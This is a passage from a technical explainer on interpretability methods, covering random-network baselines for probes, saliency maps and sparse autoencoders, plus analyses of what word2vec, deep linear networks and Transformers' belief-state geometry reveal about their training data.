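| High similarity to the network's own start | The strongest signals changed little | Whether the network learned through weak signals or its output weights | Freeze the random hidden layers, train only the output, and compare accuracy |
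| High similarity to another random draw | Both networks keep some of the same structure | Whether that structure comes from the inputs | Compare both networks with the raw inputs |
| Low similarity to the network's own start | Training changed the hidden representation | Whether the labels, the images or the training settings caused the change | Train from the same start with random labels, with other images and with other settings |
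| Low similarity to another random draw | The two networks represent the inputs differently | Whether training caused the difference | Compare two untrained networks with each other |
| Low CKA but high mean CCA, with many more inputs than neurons | The emphasis changed more than the content | Whether the new emphasis depends on the data | Check whether it recurs with true labels but not with random ones |
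| Untrained networks more alike than trained ones | Training reduced agreement on these inputs | Whether trained networks agree about the same things as untrained ones | Compare trained networks with untrained ones |
| Early layers alike after training on two datasets, later layers different | Early layers depend less on which of the two datasets was used | Whether very different data would give the same early layers | Train on images with different statistics, such as medical scans |
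| Early layers reach their final state first | Early layers stop changing sooner | Whether they learned quickly or started close to their final state | Measure the similarity between step 0 and the final state |

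## Can interpretability methods tell a trained network from a random one?

A similarity score compares two networks, but most interpretability methods describe one network at a time. For example, a method may highlight the pixels that influenced a decision or list the words that activate part of a layer. An untrained network is a good test of such a method because we know the network has learned nothing. If the method describes an untrained network as convincingly as a trained one, its descriptions are not evidence of learning, even when they are accurate.

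### Saliency maps, probes and a dead salmon

A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect a classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and found that some maps still looked plausible. This could happen when a map mostly traces outlines. On a photo of a dog, such a map will seem to show that the network is responding to the dog, even if the network has learned nothing about dogs.

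Linear probes have a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work from 2018 and 2019 in which probes recovered information with high accuracy from randomized embeddings. Researchers responded with two controls. A random encoder keeps the probe but replaces the trained network with a random one, which shows how much of the probe's accuracy depends on the network's training. A control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, keeps the network but replaces the labels. Every word gets an arbitrary label, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

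$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that predicts parts of speech with 95% accuracy and arbitrary labels with 92% accuracy has a selectivity of only 3 points. Most of its accuracy on parts of speech could come from recognizing individual words.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which tested many brain locations without correcting for the number of tests, found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper repeats this mistake on purpose with a randomly initialized BERT. It averages the network's activations over each of 300 film-review sentences and correlates the principal components of every layer with whether the sentence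 is positive or negative. Some correlations pass the usual threshold of $p<0.05$, as a few will by chance in so many tests, and a correction for multiple tests should remove them.

A simple probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment with some success, and this result may be genuine. A random network still gives each word a fixed embedding, so the average over a sentence depends on which words it contains, and a word like "awful" indicates sentiment. Since the probe's success doesn't show that the network had learned about sentiment, the paper recommends running the whole analysis on random networks too and comparing the results. One can then estimate a p-value as for shuffled rows, with $K$ random networks in place of $K$ shuffles.

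### Sparse autoencoders and how researchers score them

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction. An activation pattern $x$ is then a sum of a few of these directions $f_j$:

$$x=\sum_j a_jf_j,\qquad\text{with almost all } a_j=0$$

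A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such directions from activations alone. In the TopK version,

$$z=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights until the reconstruction $\hat x$ is close to $x$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is then the direction of one learned feature, and $z_j$ measures how active feature $j$ is at the current token.

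A large SAE has far too many features for people to inspect, so researchers use language models to describe them. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes an open-source pipeline for this, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods. The procedure works as follows:

1. Collect the passages in which a feature is most active, and ask a language model for a short explanation of what they have in common.
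2. Take further passages. In some, put markers around tokens where the feature was active, and in others, around tokens where it was not.
3. Give a language model the explanation and these passages, and ask it which markers are in the right place.
4. Compute the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

This is fuzzing. A related test, detection, asks only whether the feature is active somewhere in a passage.

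### Random Pythia models get high scores too

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used these scores to compare trained and random language models in a paper first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual stream activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model.

| Version | Weights | Embeddings | What a comparison with the trained model tests |
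|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | – |
| Step 0 | Original random starting weights | Original random ones | The effect of all training |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Noise with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Noise, but fixed for each token | The arrangement of the weights, apart from their overall scale |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | The same noise | Trained, as is the output layer | Training in the layers between embedding and output |
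| Noise control | Trained | New noise every time a token occurs | Whether the score drops when words have no consistent embedding |

Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had neurons, with 32 active at a time. It was trained on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, a large public text dataset. Heap and colleagues then scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model both to write explanations of the features and to test those explanations.

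The scores for the trained and random models were close to each other and far from those for the noise control. The same was true of most measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed activations. The re-randomized models resembled the trained model even more closely than the step-0 model did, which Heap and colleagues attribute to the scale of the weights. One standard measure, the increase in a model's prediction error when reconstructions replace its activations, was uninformative because a random model predicts badly with either the original or the reconstructed activations.

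The average scores appear only in plots, but the paper also lists scores for individual features of the largest model, two from each layer examined. The next table averages them. It also includes an entropy measure of how many different tokens activate a feature. If $p_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

It is zero when a feature responds to only one token. (The listed values seem to be rescaled, since features in the noise control respond to many unrelated words but average less than 0.6.)

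| Version | Score, layers 0–8 | Entropy, layers 0–8 | Score, layers 12–16 | Entropy, layers 12–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Noise control | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

These averages come from only ten features per version, so the gaps between the trained and random scores could easily be due to chance. The entropies in the later layers follow the pattern that Heap and colleagues found in the full samples. Features in the trained models became less tied to single tokens with depth, while most features in the random models kept responding to only one or a few tokens.

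Individual features make the difference clearer. At layer 16 of the re-randomized model, one feature responds almost exclusively to the word "record", with an entropy of 0.001 and a score of 0.97. A feature at the same layer of the trained model has an entropy of 0.41 and almost the same score, 0.96. Its examples include house numbers in Austrian, Swiss, Italian and German addresses, which take context to recognize. The automatic explanation gets a near-perfect score even though it mentions only numbers used as identifiers or reference values and leaves out what is most interesting about the feature.

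An explanation can score well even when it names the wrong token. In the re-randomized model, one feature's listed examples are all words like "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted", but its explanation is about the token "ol" as a part of words and still scores 0.93. Perhaps the explanation's general remark about word endings was enough to pick out the correctly marked passages. To score well, an explanation seems to need only to separate a feature's tokens from arbitrary ones, which is much easier than explaining the feature.

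In the random models, features with high entropy usually had low scores. The trained model had some features with high entropy and high scores. These features respond to many different tokens but still have a recognizable meaning. Averaging the scores hides this difference.

Heap and colleagues checked whether their choice of SAE could explain the results. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results for two models, and so did using dictionaries between 16 and 128 times as wide as the layer. A weak SAE for the 1-billion-parameter model, with only twice as many features as neurons and four active at a time, reconstructed activations clearly worse than the standard one. Its explanation scores were still similar, so the scores failed to separate good SAEs from poor ones, in addition to failing to separate trained networks from random ones.

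### Does the sparse structure come from the text or the network?

A random network might produce features that are easy to explain because text already has sparse structure and random layers preserve it, or because the random layers create sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues built toy models of both possibilities.

Preservation is simple for a linear layer. Suppose that a few active features $z$ produce an input through a matrix $D$, with a little noise $\varepsilon$ added. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

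$$x=Dz+\varepsilon\quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon$$

The same few features are active, but their directions are now the columns of $WD$ instead of $D$. An SAE can search for these directions just as it did for the old ones. In a small example with a ReLU network, three sparse features compressed into two dimensions remained visible in the output and looked slightly better separated than before.

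One experiment tested whether random layers also create sparse structure. It used inputs generated from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and Gaussian controls with the same mean and standard deviation but no features. SAEs were trained on both sets of inputs, then on the outputs a random two-layer network produced from them. At the same reconstruction accuracy, SAEs could represent the structured inputs much more sparsely than the Gaussian ones. This gap almost closed at the output, where the random network had made even the Gaussian data look fairly sparse. Real word embeddings and their Gaussian controls also became sparser after passing through such a network.

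Heap and colleagues leave open which mechanism matters more in a random Transformer. When they send featureless noise through a network as a control, explanation scores stay at chance, so any sparse structure the network creates there has no meaning that a reader could describe. This suggests that creating sparse structure may help explain why SAEs reconstruct a random network's activations well, but that the high explanation scores depend on words having consistent embeddings. The evidence is not conclusive, because the control uses trained layers, which may treat noise differently from random ones.

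The size of the SAE's dictionary also matters. Pythia models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the SAEs for the largest model have 262,144 features, more than five per token. Random layers largely preserve differences between inputs, so an SAE this large could give each common token its own feature. Explaining such a feature as "the word 'record'" would be correct and easy to test, even if the network had learned nothing.

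### Where the random baseline did separate the models

Bricken and colleagues had tried a random-weight control on a one-layer Transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). The SAE found many features for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Other features responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find a sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone could explain. Their result fits well with the entropies in the Pythia models, but they reached a different verdict because they read the features themselves, whereas an average explanation score counts a single-token feature as a success.

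Board games allow a stricter test, because the true state of the board is known. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Transformers that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello, and compared them with SAEs trained on random versions of those models. They scored features by how well they captured facts about the board, such as which piece stands on a square. The SAEs for the random models did much worse. Features that only repeat the current token can't score highly on this test, because a single move doesn't give the state of the whole board, and a network has to combine many moves to represent it.

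Like the search procedure in *The Signs Were Always There*, a method can pass the test if it looks for something the input doesn't already supply.

Another way to avoid structure from the input is to analyse the weights without running the network at all. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated neurons as points joined by connections, with the absolute value of each weight as the strength of the connection. They divided the neurons into 12 groups and measured how much of each group's connection strength leads outside it:

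$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections from group $X_i$ to neurons outside it, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the total over all connections of the neurons in the group. The sum is 0 if the 12 groups are unconnected and about 11 if the neurons are divided at random into equal groups. Untrained fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so the best division the clustering procedure found was only slightly better than a random one.

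Training usually lowered the n-cut, but possibly only because some weights had become much larger than others. Filan and colleagues therefore added a second baseline by shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement.

The results depended on how the networks had been trained. Most of the fully connected networks were more clustered than at initialization, except those trained with both pruning (the removal of weak connections) and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Larger convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 without pruning were no more clustered than untrained ones. All six ImageNet models tested, which other researchers had trained, were more clustered than nearly all of their shuffled versions. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) had used 320 shuffles per network and also found that results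 varied between datasets. Every network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) was more clustered than all its shuffled versions, as were two-thirds of those trained on handwritten digits, but only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10. Even the pruned networks were still fairly undivided in absolute terms.

Clustering can thus show that training has organized a network's weights, but its absence doesn't show that a network is untrained. Clustering also gives limited information about the training data. Filan and colleagues trained networks on pairs of digit images placed side by side, with the last digit of their sum as the label. The networks were more clustered relative to their shuffles when the two digits were different than when they were the same. The researchers expected this result if separate groups of neurons processed the two halves. But they also found that clustering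 developed as networks learned to memorize random images, so clustered weights don't require meaningful training data.

### Are SAEs at fault, or the scores?

The first version of the Pythia paper concluded that SAEs might give only limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The revised version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (ICLR 2026), attributes the problem to the evaluation instead, and says that SAEs may capture information in trained models that random models lack. Others still read the result as a problem for SAEs. agarriga's blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* listed it among the reasons for growing discontent with the method, but noted that not all of the paper's findings were negative.

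The revised conclusion fits the evidence better. An SAE has to reconstruct the activations it receives, so it should find single-token features if a random network's activations mainly encode the current token. The mistake is to treat a high average score as a sign of learned computation. Better metrics might still show that SAEs miss much of what trained networks compute.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the SAEs more directly, using a trained language model but making parts of the SAE random. In one baseline, the feature directions in the decoder stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder weights stayed random, so it was largely random which inputs activated each feature. A "soft-frozen" version let the feature directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or higher.

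The table shows results for Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. The probe uses only the most informative feature. SAE designs and numbers of active features differ somewhat between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Random decoder | Random encoder |
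|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Explanation accuracy | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | Above 0.7 for about 30% of features |
| Probe accuracy | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't certify that an SAE has found meaningful features. This seems right for the probe, because some of the 73,728 features will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The other tests support the conclusion less strongly, because the close matches come from the soft-frozen version, which training can still change substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start $r$ can be written as $0.8\,r+0.6\,u$, where training can set $u$ to any direction perpendicular to $r$. It can therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, whereas two random directions in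 a layer of this width (2,304 neurons) typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The SAEs with a fully random decoder or encoder explained much less variance and did worse at causal editing.

Their experiment with artificial data is stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE with exactly the right number of features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The TopK design, which Heap and colleagues also used, did best with 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the other designs found only 3 of the 3,200. Some SAEs therefore miss most of the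 features, at least on artificial data, and this can't be detected from the usual reconstruction score.

### More powerful methods need stricter baselines

Intervening on a network doesn't remove the problem. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm that a network might use and look for the part of its activations that holds each variable in the algorithm. They then replace that part with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

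Researchers first transform the activations with an alignment map, usually a linear one, to find the relevant part. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so the activations still identify the input. A powerful enough map can therefore compute the algorithm's variables itself, much as a flexible stitch could compute a signal that the first network lacked.

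In practice, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialized Pythia models, on a task where a model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. But Sutter and colleagues found that as training went on, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy. Comparing how complex the map has to be for a trained and a random network may therefore be more informative than comparing their best accuracies, just as a probe's selectivity can be more informative than its raw accuracy.

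Choosing the random network also takes care. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives to randomizing every weight, including resetting only one block of layers, rotating a representation at random, and using a partly trained checkpoint. Resetting one block tests whether a finding depends on training in that block, and a partly trained checkpoint can show whether the finding appeared early in training.

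The most important control when using an SAE to investigate unknown training data is a re-randomized copy of the model, run on the same text. The SAE learns its features from text the investigator chose, which may have little in common with the model's training data. In the Pythia experiment, the feature for "record" in a network with random layers came from the RedPajama text and the model's embeddings. If the embeddings had also been random, such a feature would have contained no information about the model's training data.

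## What can a trained network's representations reveal about its data?

For a few simple kinds of network, we can calculate the trained representation from statistics of the training data. The calculation shows which statistics the representation records and what information it loses. If two datasets lead to the same representation, we can't tell from it which one the network was trained on.

### Word embeddings and pair counts

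Researchers understand this best for word2vec, a 2013 program that learns an embedding for every word in a collection of text. Its usual training method, skip-gram with negative sampling, uses real and fake pairs of words. Each word $w$ forms a real pair with every word $c$ within a few positions of it. For each real pair, the program makes $k$ fake ones by combining $w$ with words drawn at random, common words more often than rare ones. Every word has two vectors, one for its role as $w$ and one for its role as a neighbour $c$. The program estimates the probability that a pair is real as $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x=w\cdot c$ is the dot product of the pair's vectors.

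In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products are best for this task. Let $P(w,c)$ be the share of real pairs that consist of $w$ and $c$, and let $P(w)$ and $P(c)$ be how often each word occurs in its role. For every real pair there are $k$ fakes, so training tries to maximize

$$P(w,c)\log\sigma(x)+k\,P(w)P(c)\log\sigma(-x)$$

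The derivative is zero when $P(w,c)\,\sigma(-x)=k\,P(w)P(c)\,\sigma(x)$. Since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)=e^x$, this gives

$$w\cdot c=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)P(c)}-\log k$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is zero if they occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they do so more often. Training therefore approximately factors a large matrix, with an entry for every pair of words, into two smaller matrices of word vectors.

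Suppose that two words have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, that their joint probability is 0.004, and that $k=5$. If the words were independent, their joint probability would be 0.0002, so the pair is 20 times as common as expected, and the entry is $\ln 20-\ln 5\approx1.39$. The pair appears as a real pair four times for every time it appears as a fake, so it is real with probability 0.8, which equals $\sigma(1.39)$ after rounding.

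We can also use the formula in reverse. Someone who has both sets of vectors and knows $k$ and the word frequencies can calculate how often any two words occurred together:

$$P(w,c)=k\,P(w)P(c)\,e^{w\cdot c}$$

In the example, this gives $5\times0.0002\times4=0.004$. The vectors would then record only the training text's pair counts, though almost exactly. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contribute the same pairs, so no calculation could recover which one the text contained.

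In practice the reversal is much harder. People usually keep the word vectors and discard the neighbour vectors, but the formula only determines the products of the two. As with the layers of a network, many sets of word vectors, with different similarities among them, are consistent with the same products. The original software also draws its fake pairs in proportion to word counts raised to the power 3/4, so anyone who assumed ordinary frequencies would recover the wrong numbers.

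The derivation also assumes that every dot product can take its best value independently of the others, which requires very long vectors. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With $k=5$, the training objective ended 39% away from its optimum for vectors of 100 numbers and 7% away for vectors of 1,000, the longest they tried. No finite vectors could reach the optimum exactly, because the PMI of two words that never occur together is $\log 0=-\infty$.

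Vectors that are too short can't reproduce the values for all word pairs exactly. Errors on frequent pairs add more to the training loss, so Levy and Goldberg expected word2vec to reproduce those pairs more accurately than rare ones. Short embeddings are therefore poor evidence about anything that occurred only a few times in the training text.

### What short vectors keep

The formula doesn't determine which approximation word2vec finds when its vectors are short. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found one by simplifying the training objective. They approximated it for small dot products and chose weights that make errors on all pairs count equally. Training then amounts to finding word vectors whose dot products are as close as possible, in squared error, to the matrix

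$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the joint probability of words $i$ and $j$. This is close to PMI for pairs that occur together about as often as chance predicts, but it always lies between $-2$ and $2$. The pair from the example has an entry of 1.81 instead of 3.00, and words that never occur together have an entry of $-2$ instead of minus infinity.

The approximation was tested with vectors of 200 numbers for 10,000 words, trained on two billion words and word pieces of Wikipedia. The analogy test consists of questions like "man is to woman as king is to what?", and the other two tests compare the similarity of word vectors with human ratings.

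| Source of the vectors | Analogies correct | Correlation with ratings, MEN | Correlation with ratings, WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified training | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Direct factorization of $M$ | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Direct factorization of PMI, negative entries set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Direct factorization of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

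Factorizing $M$ works almost as well as word2vec and requires no network training. Plain PMI does badly because the approximation mostly fits its huge negative entries for word pairs that rarely occur together. The human ratings barely distinguish the other methods, so most of the evidence that the simplified version learns what word2vec learns comes from the analogies and a comparison of the vectors' main directions.

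Vectors of length $d$ record the $d$ strongest eigenvectors of $M$, apart from an arbitrary rotation, and training adds them one at a time, starting with the strongest. Each eigenvector is a pattern of high and low values across the vocabulary. On Wikipedia, the strongest three corresponded to names from biographies, to government and to geography. These are common topics in an encyclopedia, so someone who had only the vectors could make a reasonable guess about the kind of text used for training. By the hundredth eigenvector, the patterns no longer had a clear meaning.

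Besides the approximation and the equal weights, the derivation assumes very small starting weights, one vector per word instead of two, and training on the exact statistics in infinitely small steps. Part of the argument for random starting weights has not yet been rigorously proved, but the predicted learning curves matched those from training under ordinary conditions well.

### Why months form a circle

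In many language models, the representations of the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this from the matrix $M$. They assume that how strongly two months are associated depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that January and March have the same entry as June and August. Let $C(\Delta)$ be the entry for months $\Delta$ apart. If we multiply the matrix by a cosine wave with a period of one year, we get the same wave back, multiplied by a constant:

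$$\sum_{j=1}^{12}C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12}=\lambda\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12},\qquad \lambda=\sum_{\Delta}C(\Delta)\cos\frac{2\pi\Delta}{12}$$

So the cosine wave is an eigenvector, and the sine wave with the same period is another with the same $\lambda$. The embedding of month $i$ has coordinates proportional to $\cos(2\pi i/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi i/12)$ along these two directions, which puts the months evenly around a circle. Waves with shorter periods are also eigenvectors, but they have less variance. If the association falls off exponentially with a typical range of three months, the one-year wave has about three times the variance of the half-year wave.

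Historical years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues found all three shapes in word embeddings from Wikipedia and in the hidden layers of large language models. They also proved that a linear probe can read dates and positions from the first few waves. A probe that finds a city's latitude in a language model is therefore no evidence that the training data included maps, because text in which neighbouring places tend to appear together is enough to produce the same result.

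The researchers then removed all the entries for pairs of months from the Wikipedia matrix and computed a vector of 1,000 numbers for each of 25,000 words. The months (leaving out May, which is also a verb) still formed a circle in the correct order, and the dot products between their vectors were close to the deleted association strengths.

The months keep their order because thousands of other words also follow the seasons. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. The seasonal pattern is therefore strong across the whole vocabulary, and deleting the $12^2=144$ entries for pairs of months hardly affects it. Adding a handful of seasonal words to the months restored their order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*,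 explain a similar finding about analogies. The relation between "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" survives in the vectors even if the corpus contains none of the word pairs involved.

The researchers had removed every co-occurrence of two months from the training text, but the associations between months in those 1,000-number vectors would lead us to conclude that months often occurred together there. Short vectors record patterns that many words share, and those patterns fill in missing details. With vectors as long as the vocabulary, we would have seen that the pairs were missing.

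The circle alone is also weak evidence of which corpus the vectors came from. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries, such as those among musical chords, where it predicts the circle of fifths known from music theory. In each case, any data with the same symmetry give the same kind of shape. Australian text should produce a circle of months too, but with "ski" near July and "beach" near January. To tell Australian from European text, we would have to look at where the seasonal words lie relative to the months.

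The proofs cover word embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it occurs. Large language models also use context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, for example, the circle of months becomes more regular from layer to layer. No comparable theory exists for the use of context.

### Deep linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved a case with a hidden layer and separate inputs and outputs. Their network is linear, with output $\hat y=W_2W_1x$. The input $x$ identifies an item, and the network learns to predict the item's properties $y$. The inputs are uncorrelated, so before training all pairs of items are equally similar, apart from random fluctuations. Any similarity that develops in the hidden layer must come from the properties.

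Everything depends on the matrix of correlations between properties and items, which a singular value decomposition splits into separate distinctions:

$$\Sigma^{yx}=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha\,u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top$$

Here $v_\alpha$ describes how distinction $\alpha$ divides the items, $u_\alpha$ lists the properties that go with it, and $s_\alpha$ is its strength. If the weights start small, the network learns each distinction separately. Its strength in the network grows from a small value $a_0$ along an S-shaped curve:

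$$a_\alpha(t)=\frac{s_\alpha\,e^{2s_\alpha t/\tau}}{e^{2s_\alpha t/\tau}-1+s_\alpha/a_0}$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. Saxe and colleagues use a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose as an example. Suppose that all four grow, that the animals move, that the plants have roots, and that each item has one further property of its own. The strongest pattern is what all four have in common, with $s=1.32$. The distinction between animals and plants has $s=0.87$, and the distinctions within each pair have $s=0.5$. With $a_0=0.001$, after a time of $5\tau$ the network has learned the common pattern almost completely, the difference between animals and plants to 87% of its final strength, and the difference between canary and salmon to only 23%.

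At that point, the hidden layer would give someone a distorted picture of the data, with the canary and the salmon looking much more alike than they are. After full training, the distortion is predictable. The hidden representation of item $i$ has the value $\sqrt{s_\alpha}\,v_{\alpha i}$ along each distinction, apart from a rotation. If $K$ is the table of dot products between the items' hidden representations, then

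$$K=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha v_\alpha v_\alpha^\top,\qquad K^2=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha^2 v_\alpha v_\alpha^\top=(\Sigma^{yx})^\top\Sigma^{yx}$$

Squaring the hidden layer's similarity table gives, up to a constant, the number of properties each pair of items shares in the training data. In the example, the canary and the salmon share two properties, and the canary and the oak share one.

The vectors $u_\alpha$ don't appear in $K$, so we can tell from $K$ that the canary and the salmon share something that the plants lack, but not that it is movement. A dataset about four machines with the same pattern of shared parts would give an identical table. To identify the properties, we would need the output weights $W_2$ and the meaning of each output, which a similarity score between hidden layers doesn't include.

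Real networks break several of the assumptions. Their inputs are correlated, which can speed up or slow down learning. If the weights start large in a very wide network, training may be "lazy", leaving the hidden layer almost unchanged. The order of learning also depends on the loss function. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that the exact solution requires squared error, whereas language models usually train with cross-entropy loss. In the paper's simplified model of next-word prediction, a weighted version of the squared error makes the network learn all the distinctions at once.

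Still, the main prediction seems to hold beyond linear networks. Saxe and colleagues compared their solution with an earlier nonlinear network that had learned about plants and animals. That network also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues tested whether a Transformer's activations reveal the process that generated its training data, as well as simple statistics such as word pairs and item properties. They used hidden Markov processes, which are always in one of a few hidden states. At each step, the process emits a symbol and may move to another state, with probabilities that depend on the current state. They trained the network only on the symbols.

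An ideal observer who knows the process can't be sure which state it is in, but can keep a probability for each state. Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities a belief state. Let $\eta$ be the current belief, as a row of numbers, and let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entries give the probability of emitting symbol $x$ and moving from one state to another. After seeing $x$, the new belief is

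$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing $x$.

For example, suppose a process has two hidden states and stays in its current state with probability 0.9. In state 1 it emits A with probability 0.8 and otherwise B, and in state 2 the probabilities are swapped. An observer who starts at 50% for each state and then sees an A raises the probability of state 1 to 80%. The process may then change state, which lowers the probability to $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\%$. After a second A, the same steps give 84%.

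If a process has three hidden states, an observer's belief about the current state is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs after all possible sequences can form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small Transformer to predict the next symbol of such a process. They used linear regression to predict the observer's belief from the network's activations after each sequence, and the fractal appeared when they plotted the predictions.

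An untrained Transformer is an important baseline because some fit is likely even without training. The belief depends mostly on the last few symbols, and random layers preserve a good deal of information about their inputs. Shai and colleagues tracked the plot during training and found that the fractal emerged gradually.

Another of their processes emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on both. Some beliefs about it lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The trained network distinguished these beliefs, which it wouldn't have needed to do if it represented only the next symbol's probabilities. The information was spread over several layers, so examining only the last layer would have missed part of it.

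This is stronger evidence about the data than a list of frequent symbols, because it concerns the process that produced the sequences. But the regression needs the correct beliefs as its target, and the researchers could calculate these only because they had designed the process. The experiment confirms the process they designed, but it doesn't show how to discover an unknown one.

Even a perfect fit doesn't show which process generated the data. Suppose we replace state 1 with two copies that behave identically and that the process enters equally often. The symbols have the same probabilities as before, and the belief in each copy is half the old belief in state 1. A linear regression would fit the new beliefs just as well as the old ones. Activations can at best reveal what matters for predicting the symbols, so they can't distinguish between two hidden mechanisms that produce symbols with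 the same probabilities.

### From the model back to the data

Many researchers expect similar results for larger networks. Chris Olah, who works on interpreting neural networks, wrote in 2015 that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) quote this remark in *You Are What You Eat* and develop it into a general account. In their account, patterns in the data determine which weights give a low loss. This steers training, which builds the internal structure that determines how the network behaves on new inputs.

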